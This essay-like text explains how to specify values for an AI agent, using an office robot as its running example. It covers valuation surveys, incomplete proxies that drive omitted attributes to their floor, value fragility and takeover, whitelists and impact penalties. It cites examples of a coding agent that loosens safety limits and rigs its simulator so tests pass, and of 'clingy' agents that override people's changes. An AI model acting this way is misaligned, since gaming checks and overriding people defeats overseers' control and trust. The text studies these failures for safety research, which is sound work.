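The counting argument rules out a table with a separate entry for each state, but not a compact function, which calculates a value for any state from a manageable set of numbers. The plain sum is one such function, since its 1,500 weights give a value to all 10⁴⁵¹ states. A rule against placing liquids near electronics is another, and in an office with 20 containers and 30 devices it would replace 600 separate pair weights. A trained neural network is also a compact function, although it may not give correct values for cases people were not asked about.

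The size of the human brain is also a good reason to think that some compact function exists. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between its cells, so no one can hold 10⁴⁵¹ independent opinions about an office. Whatever produces a person's judgement of a state must be much smaller than the table. The number of states doesn't make this function hard to write down, but it may be hard for other reasons, and it may need facts about the owner's life that no list of the room's contents includes.

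The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much structure human concern has, which is an empirical question. Researchers could ask people to rate states of a room in which several features change at once, fit a plain sum to some of the ratings, and check how well it predicts the others. They could then add terms for pairs and larger groups of features and see how much the predictions improve. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes additive models as by far the most commonly used in practice, but Braziunas and Boutilier attribute this to how easy the models are to assess, so the models' popularity doesn't show how well they fit what people value.

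Such a test would also have to measure more than average accuracy. A plain sum might predict 99% of the ratings and still give a high score to putting the vase beside a laptop, because that combination rarely came up. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), the later, published version of Nayebi's work, argues that limited samples from a large space systematically miss rare states with high losses. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of the space instead of covering all of it evenly. For the office, most of the 130 days' worth of pair questions would then be about water, electricity, heat and irreplaceable objects, and hardly any about whether colours match.

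## Whether people could supply the values

If each judgement takes ten seconds, the owner of the office could fill in a plain map in an afternoon, provided they have an answer to each question. They can say at once that a whole vase is better than a broken one. Saying how much better is harder, partly because it is unclear what the number would measure.

### A value belongs to a change

Someone would give up a great deal to keep their last litre of drinking water but would hardly notice losing one litre out of a thousand. "The value of the water" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody states how much there is and how much would be lost. Economists call the value of gaining or losing one unit the marginal value, and it usually falls as the quantity grows.

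A person can value only the difference between two states, V(s′) − V(s). This is hard to see in the example map because a feature such as "vase whole" has only two settings, so its weight of 5 is already the value of the change from broken to whole. If a feature counts litres, a single weight can't be right for both the first litre and the thousandth. A function that scores whole states can handle this, but someone then has to supply values for many different quantities instead of one value per litre.

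The same problem arises with land. In its technical documentation, the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife accepts a constant value per acre for judging the protection of 10,000 acres of habitat. It warns that the same figure would overstate what people are willing to pay to protect a million acres, because each additional acre brings less benefit.

### Pricing the whole Earth

The closest anyone has come to a value map of an entire environment is probably a 1997 estimate in *Nature* by the ecological economist Robert Costanza and twelve colleagues. They divided the Earth's surface into 16 biomes, such as open ocean, tropical forest and wetland, and listed 17 services that ecosystems provide, such as pollination, water supply and recreation. Using published studies and a few calculations of their own, they estimated the yearly dollar value of each service per hectare of each biome. They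 then multiplied these figures by the area of each biome and added up the results. The total was 16 to 54 trillion dollars a year, with an average of 33 trillion, when the world's gross national product was about 18 trillion.

This is a weighted sum, with areas as the features and dollars per hectare as the weights. Most of the weights came from studies of small changes, such as the loss of one marsh, and the team applied them to every hectare on the planet. Toman (1998), in *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services*, objected that such a total has no meaning without a stated alternative. If the alternative is a world with no ecosystems, no compensation would be enough, because nobody would be alive to enjoy it. The total also cannot be what people would pay to prevent that loss, because they did not have 33 trillion dollars a year.

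Defenders of this kind of accounting reply that societies price nature whether they mean to or not. A government that drains a marsh to build a car park has implied that the marsh is worth less, and it may help to state the implied value openly. This is a good argument for valuing the marsh against the car park, but it gives little support to calculating a total value for the biosphere, because no government is choosing whether to keep it.

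In 2021 the United Nations adopted a framework for ecosystem accounts. Its monetary accounts use exchange values, roughly what a service would sell for if there were a market in it. These values leave out any benefit to buyers beyond the price, and the value people place on nature they never use. Using exchange values makes the accounts comparable with national income, but statisticians who follow the framework are no longer trying to record everything people care about.

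### Asking about birds

When a robot moves through someone else's room, it most needs to know about value that doesn't depend on use. The owner may value a vase, for example, without ever touching it. Since no market reveals this kind of value, economists ask people about it directly in stated-preference surveys. The oldest form is contingent valuation, in which respondents read a description of a change and a way of paying for it, then say how much they would pay.

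The best-known test of whether the answers make sense followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon expected a court case over the damage and paid for research on the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) questioned visitors to two shopping malls in Georgia about migratory waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would save the birds. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds, and each person saw only one number.

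| Birds saved | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The three sets of answers showed no statistically significant differences in direct comparisons. The answers varied so much that a real increase of up to about $37 between the smallest number of birds and the largest could have gone undetected, but nothing close to a hundredfold increase could have. Economists call this weak response to quantity scope insensitivity. Falling marginal value could explain part of it, since the last thousand birds may matter less than the first. But it would be strange for 2,000 birds to be worth $80 and the next 198,000 to be worth $8. Respondents may have been naming a suitable contribution to a good cause, with little regard to the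 number of birds.

Exxon's funding is a reason for caution, although Desvousges recalled in a preface to the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass. Kevin Boyle, another member of the team, pointed out in the foreword that the design was demanding. A shopper can compare a small bag of rice with a large one beside it, but these respondents had nothing to compare their number with. Surveys that show each person several levels of damage find more sensitivity to scope, though Boyle also cited evidence that they may exaggerate the amounts more.

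The last column of the table is worrying for a value map because a designer who wanted a weight for one bird would get 4 cents from the first survey and less than a twentieth of a cent from the third. The same problem could arise on a small scale in the office. If the owner gives the same figure for protecting one sheet of paper as for protecting all twenty, the weight per sheet differs by a factor of twenty depending on which question the owner answered.

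### The dispute over surveys

Economists still disagree about how to interpret such results. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, identified three problems that persisted after two decades of research. People state larger amounts than they would actually pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers change too little with the scale of what they are valuing. He concluded that respondents often have no stable preferences to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers solve these problems, Hausman would give the surveys "zero weight" in public decisions. He would rely instead on elected politicians, or on trustees who estimate the cost of restoring a damaged habitat.

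Carson (2012) replied in the same journal issue that leaving a loss out of the analysis gives it a value of zero, while prohibiting it outright gives it an infinite one. A survey can at least produce a value in between. His team had estimated for the state of Alaska that Americans would pay about 3 billion dollars to avoid another spill like the Exxon Valdez. An estimate co-written by Hausman put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at 4 million dollars. If the larger figure is even roughly right, counting only what people used would have missed nearly all of the damage.

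Carson also argued that stopping people in a shopping mall is a poor way to survey them. Respondents should believe that the government may act on their answers and that everyone would have to pay, for instance through a tax, and they should then accept or reject a stated price. He and Theodore Groves had shown in theory that, under these conditions, a respondent has the same reason to answer truthfully as in a binding vote. A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow gave the method cautious support in 1993, judging that a well-conducted study could be a starting point for a court assessing damages. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, answered Hausman point by point and claimed only that the debate was still open.

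One of Hausman's three problems, that people overstate what they would pay, looks manageable. In his foreword to the work of Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle cited a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones and found a median overstatement of 35%. A researcher can correct for an error of known size. The error also seems to be smaller for things people are used to buying. Hypothetical and cash offers for strawberries did not differ significantly, and three experiments with deer-hunting permits found errors of 25%, 33% and zero. So an owner could probably give usable figures for the rug and the phone, which have shop prices. The owner would have less experience to draw on when valuing the order papers are in or a door left open, because people don't buy such things.

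Carson's defence is more persuasive for a single public decision than for a value map. The Exxon Valdez survey used 39 pages of questions and explanation, plus 24 pages of maps, photographs and cards, to value one plan. A vase needs less explanation than an oil spill, but nobody could prepare questions about 1,500 features with similar care. The numbers in a map also have to be consistent with one another, because the robot will weigh each against all the others.

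### Preferences formed while answering

Suppose the owner would wait up to two extra minutes for the box if that saved the vase, but says the box would have to arrive twenty minutes sooner to make up for a broken vase. Carson argues that this kind of gap need not be a mistake. Economic theory predicts a large gap when the thing at stake has no close substitute. It also implies that someone who already has a right to a thing should be asked what they would accept for losing it, so the weight for the owner's own vase should reflect the twenty minutes. The right figure is less clear for a vase in a shared corridor, where people may dispute who has a right to what.

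The order of the questions also matters, because people tend to value something more when they are asked about it first than when it comes later in a list. Carson regards this as ordinary economics, since each imagined purchase leaves less money for the next and may make it less necessary. But a map needs one weight per feature. If the owner answers 1,500 questions in a row, the weights will depend on the order, but if each question is treated as the first, the weights will add up to more than protecting everything is worth.

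Other findings are harder to reconcile with any fixed value. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported on people who chose between two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a large prize. Many who chose the first bet put a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. No single pair of weights can fit both answers, because the first bet would have to be worth more than the second to explain the choice, and less to explain the prices.

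Psychologists explain results like these by saying that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it. Thinking about a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Carson argues that some differences between survey formats arise because each format gives respondents different incentives, so even a perfectly rational person would answer them differently. He adds that marketing researchers and experimental economists find such differences too, and that the gap between what people will pay and what they will accept is about as large in real markets as in surveys. This is a fair reason not to single out surveys, but it also means that watching what people buy would not always give a value map one consistent set of numbers either.

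It is unclear how much of an office this affects. An owner who wants the vase intact will say so however the question is phrased. Preferences are more likely to be constructed on the spot when the owner has to compare unlike things for the first time, such as keeping the papers in order and keeping the rug free of stains. A weighted sum depends on many such comparisons.

### Two people, one rug

So far we have considered a map of only one person's values, but people can value the same thing very differently. In the bird survey, answers to the version with 2,000 birds ranged from $0 to $1,550, even after the researchers had removed implausible ones. Across all three versions, about 17% of the usable answers were zero. The mean was more than three times the median because a few people named large sums.

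Someone who wants a single weight for the birds has to choose between the mean and the median. The mean gives a respondent who offers $1,000 as much influence as forty who offer $25, while the median stays the same however far above it that respondent's offer is. More interviews would estimate both figures more precisely but wouldn't show which to use, because that depends on how much each person's concern should count. Measuring concern in money also gives richer people more influence, since they can offer more.

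Some people reject the question. Another 17% of all the respondents in the bird survey gave no number, and 8% gave a zero that the researchers classed as a protest, for example because the respondent thought the oil companies should pay for the nets. The researchers left these answers out, which is normal practice when estimating a payment. It would be a mistake for a robot to treat them as missing data or as zeros. A colleague who refuses to put a price on a private letter is probably asking for a rule that nobody may touch it, and a sum that trades everything against everything else can represent such a rule only with an enormous weight.

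In an office, ownership settles many disagreements. The robot can use only the weight that the owner gives the phone. For the rug that two people share, a map could store a separate weight for each person. This would be more accurate than an average, but the robot would still need a rule for choosing a route when the two disagree.

### Values that change after the survey

Some values change because circumstances change. John Whitehead and Thomas Hoban reported in 1999 that samples of people given the same survey five years apart differed significantly in how much they said they would pay. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for factors known to affect willingness to pay. A map can account for this kind of change if it records the conditions along with each value.

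It is harder to plan for a change in what a person cares about. A vase can become precious on the day its giver dies. Someone who has never thought about the moss on an office wall may grow fond of it after reading about moss. More thorough questioning beforehand would not have revealed this fondness, because it did not exist yet. The only remedy is to ask again, and the robot may have to act before anyone does so.

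### Error and unsettled values

These difficulties call for different responses. Write an answer as the person's true value plus an error:

answer = v + bias + noise

Noise is the random scatter in people's answers, and its effect on the mean shrinks with more data. Asking four times as many people about the 2,000 birds would cut the uncertainty in the mean (its standard error) from about $11 to about $5.50. Bias, such as people's tendency to overstate what they would pay, does not shrink with more answers, but comparing stated payments with real ones can reveal its size. Both corrections assume that there is a single v.

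If the value someone gives an item depends on how the question is asked, two forms of the question will produce two different figures. More data will improve the estimate of each but won't close the gap between them. A surveyor can test for this by asking about any item on the map in several ways, collecting enough answers to each, and checking whether the results converge. If they don't, any single number is partly the surveyor's choice. The same is true when two people have settled but different views of a rug, because better measurement will only confirm that they disagree.

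Even when a value is unsettled, knowing its limits is often enough for the robot to choose. If the owner's answers about the vase range from two minutes to twenty, the robot should take a six-second detour and reject an hour-long one, whichever answer it uses. The choice depends on the answer only for detours between two and twenty minutes. If the map stored the range instead of a single figure, the robot could recognise when a detour fell within it and ask the owner before moving.

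## What happens to things the map leaves out

Storing a range of values for the vase helps only if the vase is on the map. Suppose the owner has listed and valued 99% of what matters in the office. Whether the robot then does about 99% as well as it could with a complete map depends largely on what it can gain by sacrificing the missing 1%.

### A robot with part of the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this situation mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. People can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy objective covers J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

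The attributes also share a limit. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that rises with every attribute, so once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually, and the model assumes that it eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute settled above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state was not final. This holds for any continuous proxy that rises with each listed attribute, however carefully the designer chose which ones to list.

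An attribute at its floor may do little harm, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be the best one available. Their second theorem gives the exact condition under which a low enough floor under an omitted attribute guarantees that the robot will eventually bring utility down to any level, however bad. For every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or undesirable.

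Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes they optimise.

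The size of the loss depends on how low an attribute can fall. The best possible state sets all four attributes to 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute could fall below zero, the system would finish with about 7.07 for each of the two listed attributes and zero for the other two. The total would be about 14.1, which is a substantial loss but not a catastrophic one.

### Three goods and one budget

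A smaller example shows how the loss can become much worse. Three goods share a budget of 3, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 3, and none can fall below 0.01. Their true value is

ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃

The logarithm gives each good a falling marginal value and makes total value drop sharply when nearly all of a good is lost. The best division is (1, 1, 1), with a value of 0. Suppose the robot starts there, but its proxy is only ln x₁ + ln x₂. The robot then moves the third good's share of the budget to the first two.

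| x₁ and x₂ (each) | x₃ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.94 |
| 1.495 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

The first step barely lowers the true value. Most of the damage comes when the robot takes the last fifth of a unit to raise the proxy by about 0.13. If the floor were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the proxy would rise by less than another 0.01, but the true value would fall to −8.40.

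If the true value were instead x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the robot could reduce the third good to its minimum and the total would still be 3, because the increase in the other two would fully make up for the loss. Omission is therefore most dangerous when people need some of each good and can't replace one with another. Of the two examples, only the logarithmic one meets the second theorem's condition for disaster.

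The result also depends on where the robot starts. If it begins at (0.5, 0.5, 2), the true value is −0.69, and optimizing the same incomplete proxy raises it to 0 on the way to (1, 1, 1). A designer who watched only this stage would conclude that the proxy worked well.

### Complete lists with the wrong values

A map could also be nearly right by listing everything but giving some things the wrong weight. In the example, giving ln x₃ half its proper weight leads the robot to (1.2, 1.2, 0.6), where the true value is −0.15. Giving it a hundredth of its proper weight lowers the true value to −3.40, which is almost as bad as leaving it out. So a rough weight can be far better than none, and the owner's uncertain figures for the vase are worth having.

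This depends on the proxy having the right shape. Suppose the designer writes x₁ + x₂ + 0.99x₃ instead. A unit of the third good always scores slightly less than a unit of either of the others, so the robot still reduces the third good to its floor. A map with a constant weight per unit can therefore fail badly even when it lists every good and gets the weights almost right.

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* generalises this point. The post is by a researcher at Dovetail Research and covers work with Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino. It considers proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade those attributes off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if nothing in it can improve without something else getting worse. For any efficient state, even the one people like least, some such proxy ranks it highest. A restaurant's agent might value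 both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, yet buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

The researchers also considered testing whether an agent agrees with people about most states. In their railway example, two switches can each send a train straight on or make it turn, which gives four states. The agent agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. It would pass a test that required agreement on 75% of states and then cause the crash. When the states are continuous, such an agent can pass any test that permits some disagreement, because its error can be limited to an extremely narrow spike in value at the worst state. But these results show only that such proxies exist. The researchers acknowledge that the spiked ones are unnatural and don't estimate how often training would produce one.

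Adding something that doesn't belong on the list can also cause trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for a useful intermediate step. Suppose an agent scores 100 for reaching the real goal but then has to wait 10,000 time steps before it can score again, while staying at the intermediate step scores 5 per time step. The goal averages about 0.01 per time step, so an agent that maximises its average score will stay at the intermediate step. A designer who rewarded the office robot for keeping a clear path could get a robot that guards the path and never delivers the box.

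### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that some remedies would work. The simplest is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy gives the listed attributes their true value while the others stay fixed, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the three-goods example, a robot starting at (0.5, 1.5, 1) would even out the first two goods and leave the third alone.

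The robot has to recognise what it must leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe these things as a large and unknown set of attributes, and expect that recognising them reliably will be hard. General penalties on change are attempts to protect these attributes without a list.

Another remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain between checks. Without further assumptions, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to improve the listed ones. They also assume that it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond.

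People then have to put the right attributes in the proxy at each check. The model ranks attributes by sensitivity, which is how much utility changes per unit of budget:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

For each of the three goods, the sensitivity is 1/xᵢ. At (0.5, 0.5, 2) the sensitivities are 2, 2 and 0.5, so people should list the first two goods. As the robot approaches (1, 1, 1), the sensitivities become equal, and people should stop it.

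Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each check, people list only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From (0.5, 1, 1.5), they would list the first and third goods, and the robot would bring both to 1, level with the second. With many attributes this takes repeated rounds, but if U has diminishing returns and C has rising costs, it converges on the best possible state, so a proxy with two entries at a time can do as well as a complete map.

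The owner still needs much of the knowledge a complete map would contain. They have to notice what has become scarce and respond before the robot goes too far, instead of writing everything down in advance. An owner would probably notice a vase close to the edge of a desk, but they might not notice that the papers were out of order until they needed one. Updating the proxy at that point would not restore the order.

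### When omitted things come to no harm

The model assumes that every attribute competes with every other, but much of an office doesn't fit this assumption. A calendar on the wall isn't in the way of a robot that moves boxes across the floor, so the robot gains nothing by damaging it. Some things the map omits may even improve. If the robot clears a path for a box, it may also clear a path to the fire exit.

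Something the map leaves out is at risk if it is in the robot's way or uses something the robot could put towards its task, such as space, time, electricity or materials. For the box-moving robot, that includes the vase and the rug but probably not the moss on the wall. More things are at risk when the robot can do more. For example, a robot that can dismantle furniture has a reason to take apart a bookcase that a weaker robot would have gone round.

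Damage also depends on how hard the robot optimises. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that it takes competence to cause a disaster, since an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there. In one of their examples, a power company rewards a capable coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

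They proved a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their robot can pursue its proxy only to a limited extent, because it is penalised for moving away from the policies that someone would choose knowing nothing about the environment or what people want. If some of those policies are really better than others, then however tight the limit on information about people's values, there is a proxy that improves on those policies when optimised to the right degree. The theorem doesn't show how to find that degree, though, and the best point to stop may be hard to recognise. In the three-goods example starting from (0.5, 0.5, 2), the proxy keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall.

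Marklund and colleagues also calculated how much information a fixed objective would need in order to be safe when a very capable agent optimises it. Under their assumptions,

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the easiest single outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to reach the first safe outcome and need another to aim for, so the objective has to identify enough safe outcomes to cover such cases.

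They estimate that a coding agent would need millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to describe. But the bound can also be modest. Suppose optimising an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.001 on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the number needed to describe it in full.

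The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. As in the unstructured value table, an agent could know that a broken vase is bad at 10:00 without learning anything about a broken vase at 10:01. Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argued that this would help little because similar outcomes tend to be out of reach together. That is plausible for narrow groups but less convincing for one as broad as "box delivered and vase whole", since a capable robot could nearly always find a way to achieve that. They leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work, though much of the case that the agent would need a prohibitive amount of information depends on it.

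### Whether human value is fragile

In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued much more broadly that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shaped it were inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morality. He held that value has several dimensions, each of them essential, so losing just one could ruin everything.

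One of his examples is boredom. Without it, powerful agents might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Another is consciousness, since a civilisation could appear to flourish with nobody experiencing it. *In Praise of Boredom* lists these two and sympathy as the qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But he also wrote that not every loss would destroy all value, and that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those three qualities.

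In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He treats this as separate from whether an AI would try to take over the world. Yudkowsky's essay bears most directly on how good the future would be if an AI had already taken over.

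In another essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith looked for a formal argument behind the claim, and the closest he had seen is known as extremal Goodhart. Two measures of how good the world is may agree about familiar situations, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger space, where they may no longer agree. If they become unrelated there, the state that scores highest on the wrong measure will be, on average, no better by the right one than a state chosen at random. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different.

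Carlsmith's main concern is that the argument seems to apply to people too. Some of his friends would be happy to live in a simulation of perfect experiences, which Yudkowsky gives as an example of a future that has lost value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, about many everyday cases. But under extreme optimisation, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If any small difference in values were fatal, people could not trust one another with great power, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changed their minds.

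He doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would make a far better future than an AI with arbitrary goals, so he examines the premises. Perhaps people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Or perhaps some values saturate, so that a person who has enough of something stops competing for more. In that case, he asks why designers couldn't give an AI such values too.

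Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a single agent that can rearrange everything without anyone correcting it. In the three-goods example, value is fragile in this sense because losing one good outweighs any possible gain in the others. The fragility depends on the kind of error, since halving a weight did little damage and removing it did a great deal. Carlsmith returns to the dispute in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His approach is to control both what AIs want and what options they have, well enough to use their work safely. An office robot with a short task and an owner nearby could meet that standard with a map that would be disastrous for an agent in charge of everything.

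### A list of permitted changes

If leaving something off the list makes it worthless to the agent, one solution is to list acceptable changes instead of valued things. In 2018 Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed this approach in *Worrying about the Vase* and called it whitelisting. People approve certain changes, and the agent receives a penalty for all others.

The agent divides what it observes into objects and estimates the probability that each one belongs to each class. For example, it might give an object a 90% chance of being a vase and a 10% chance of being a heap of shards. After an action, it compares its new estimates with the old ones. If they are now 10% and 90%, 80 percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards". Unless the whitelist includes that change, a penalty proportional to the shift reduces the agent's ordinary reward. People can build the whitelist by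 showing the agent videos of acceptable changes. Each approval covers only one direction, so an agent allowed to turn shards into a vase is still penalized for turning a vase into shards.

TurnTrout tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5 × 5 squares. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. With moderate simulated sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist completed every world and broke nothing. With more noise, it failed up to 10 of the 100. The worlds were tiny and had ready-made object classes, so the test supports the basic mechanism but shows little about a real office.

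With 1,000 classes there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible changes from one class to another. Judging them all at ten seconds each would take about 116 days without rest. But if people approve 1,000 changes, the other 998,000 are penalized by default, without anyone having to judge them. This default is the main advantage over a value map.

The reversal applies only to changes that the classes can describe. Moving the phone into the corridor or shuffling the papers brings no penalty, because the phone is still a phone and the papers are still papers. TurnTrout gives the example of passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, which destroys the data but leaves the object in the same class. Finer classes would catch more of these changes, but splitting each of the 1,000 classes into 32 versions, one for each combination of five yes-or-no attributes, would raise the number of possible changes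 to about a billion. The level of detail is a problem here too, since an agent that comes to think of a tiled floor as a collection of tiles might no longer count pulling them up as a change.

TurnTrout suggested replacing the classes with points in a learned numerical space, where similar objects lie close together. The penalty for turning an object at z₁ into one at z₂ would depend on the nearest approved change, from a to b:

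penalty distance = smallest value of d(z₁, a) + d(z₂, b)

Someone who approved washing one kind of cup would then have more or less approved washing other kinds. Further investigation was needed to find out whether distances in such a space would match what people care about.

Penalising everything unlisted creates its own problems. TurnTrout said an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities, not unsafe behaviour, but he also said the agent can be "clingy", meaning that it tries to stop people from making unapproved changes as well as avoiding them itself. In one of his examples, an agent cures people of cancer and then puts them in stasis, because healthy people go on to break things. One commenter on the post called clinginess the most damning problem, since adding a safeguard to an AI with good values should not make it behave worse. Another doubted that avoiding side effects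 could help with tasks such as making money or winning a war, which require many side effects.

The better default depends on the stakes. Suppose an unlisted change would be worth 1 to the task but has a 1% chance of doing damage worth 200. Ignoring the risk loses 2 on average, while forbidding the change loses 0.99 in benefits, so forbidding it is better. If the damage were worth only 50, ignoring the risk would be better. The 1% may also be too low if it was estimated from changes picked at random, because a robot looks for changes that free up time or materials for its task, and those are more likely to harm something people value.

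The robot could also ask for permission. TurnTrout proposed that if one forbidden change kept blocking otherwise good plans, the agent could ask to add it to the whitelist. A cautious default would then block fewer good plans, but only when the robot can describe the change involved. With classes for paper and confetti, it could ask before shredding the stack on the desk, but it would have no reason to ask before shuffling the stack, because the paper would still be classed as paper.

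## Measuring change without valuing each thing

Instead of approving changes one by one, as with a whitelist, a designer can measure how much an agent has changed its environment altogether and penalise the total. Researchers call a formula for that total an impact measure. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the impact measure and μ sets how heavily impact is penalized. They wanted u to have a maximum that the agent can get close to fairly easily, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of damage. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong gave the example of an AI whose score rises with each paperclip it makes until it has made a thousand.

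With this objective, nobody has to say what each thing is worth. The wiki entry *low impact* describes the hope that "have fewer side effects" is an idea simple enough for an agent to learn with a manageable amount of training. A list of bad effects has no such simple idea behind it, and it may leave out things the agent later becomes able to affect.

### Five features of an office

The simplest impact measure is a distance between states. Suppose five yes-or-no features describe the office: whether the box is in its original place, the vase is whole, the chair is where it was, the rug is clean and the papers are in order. The robot's impact is the number of features that differ from a baseline, meaning the state that serves as the comparison. If s is the actual state and b is the baseline,

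R = |f₁(s) − f₁(b)| + … + |f₅(s) − f₅(b)|

Breaking the vase adds 1, and so does moving the chair.

As before, the robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering the box and loses 0.1 each second. The vase is empty this time, so breaking it doesn't wet the rug. The robot can go straight through the vase, push the chair aside, take a long way round or stay where it is.

| Plan | Seconds | Features changed | u | R | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 5 | U if μ = 10 |
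|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 4 | Box, vase | 9.6 | 2 | 7.6 | −0.4 | −10.4 |
| Push the chair aside | 10 | Box, chair | 9 | 2 | 7 | −1 | −11 |
| Long way round | 30 | Box | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| Stay put | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When μ is 5, the penalty makes the robot spend 26 extra seconds avoiding the vase, although nobody told it that vases matter. When μ is 1, the robot breaks the vase, and when μ is 10, it does nothing.

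But no value of μ makes the robot push the chair aside instead of breaking the vase, because the two plans have the same R and going through the vase is quicker. If something blocks the long way round, the robot breaks the vase when μ is below 4.8 and stays put when it is above.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large μ, so that the AI does nothing, and lowering it gradually until the AI does something useful. They thought this was unsafe, because a single step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In some cases, there may be no value of μ that is both safe and useful, and the office with the blocked route is one of them.

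Changing the formula for distance can make things worse. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, give an example that uses the largest single difference instead of the sum. With yes-or-no features, moving the box alone would bring R to its maximum of 1. The robot could then break the vase, stain the rug and shuffle the papers without increasing R.

### What to compare the office with

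An obvious baseline is the office as it was when the robot started, but this penalizes the robot for everyone's changes as well as its own. If a colleague picks up their phone and leaves, the robot can lower its penalty by bringing the phone back. Researchers call this interference. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary from DeepMind's safety researchers, reports that two impact measures led to interference in a simulated environment called Sushi when they used the starting state as the baseline.

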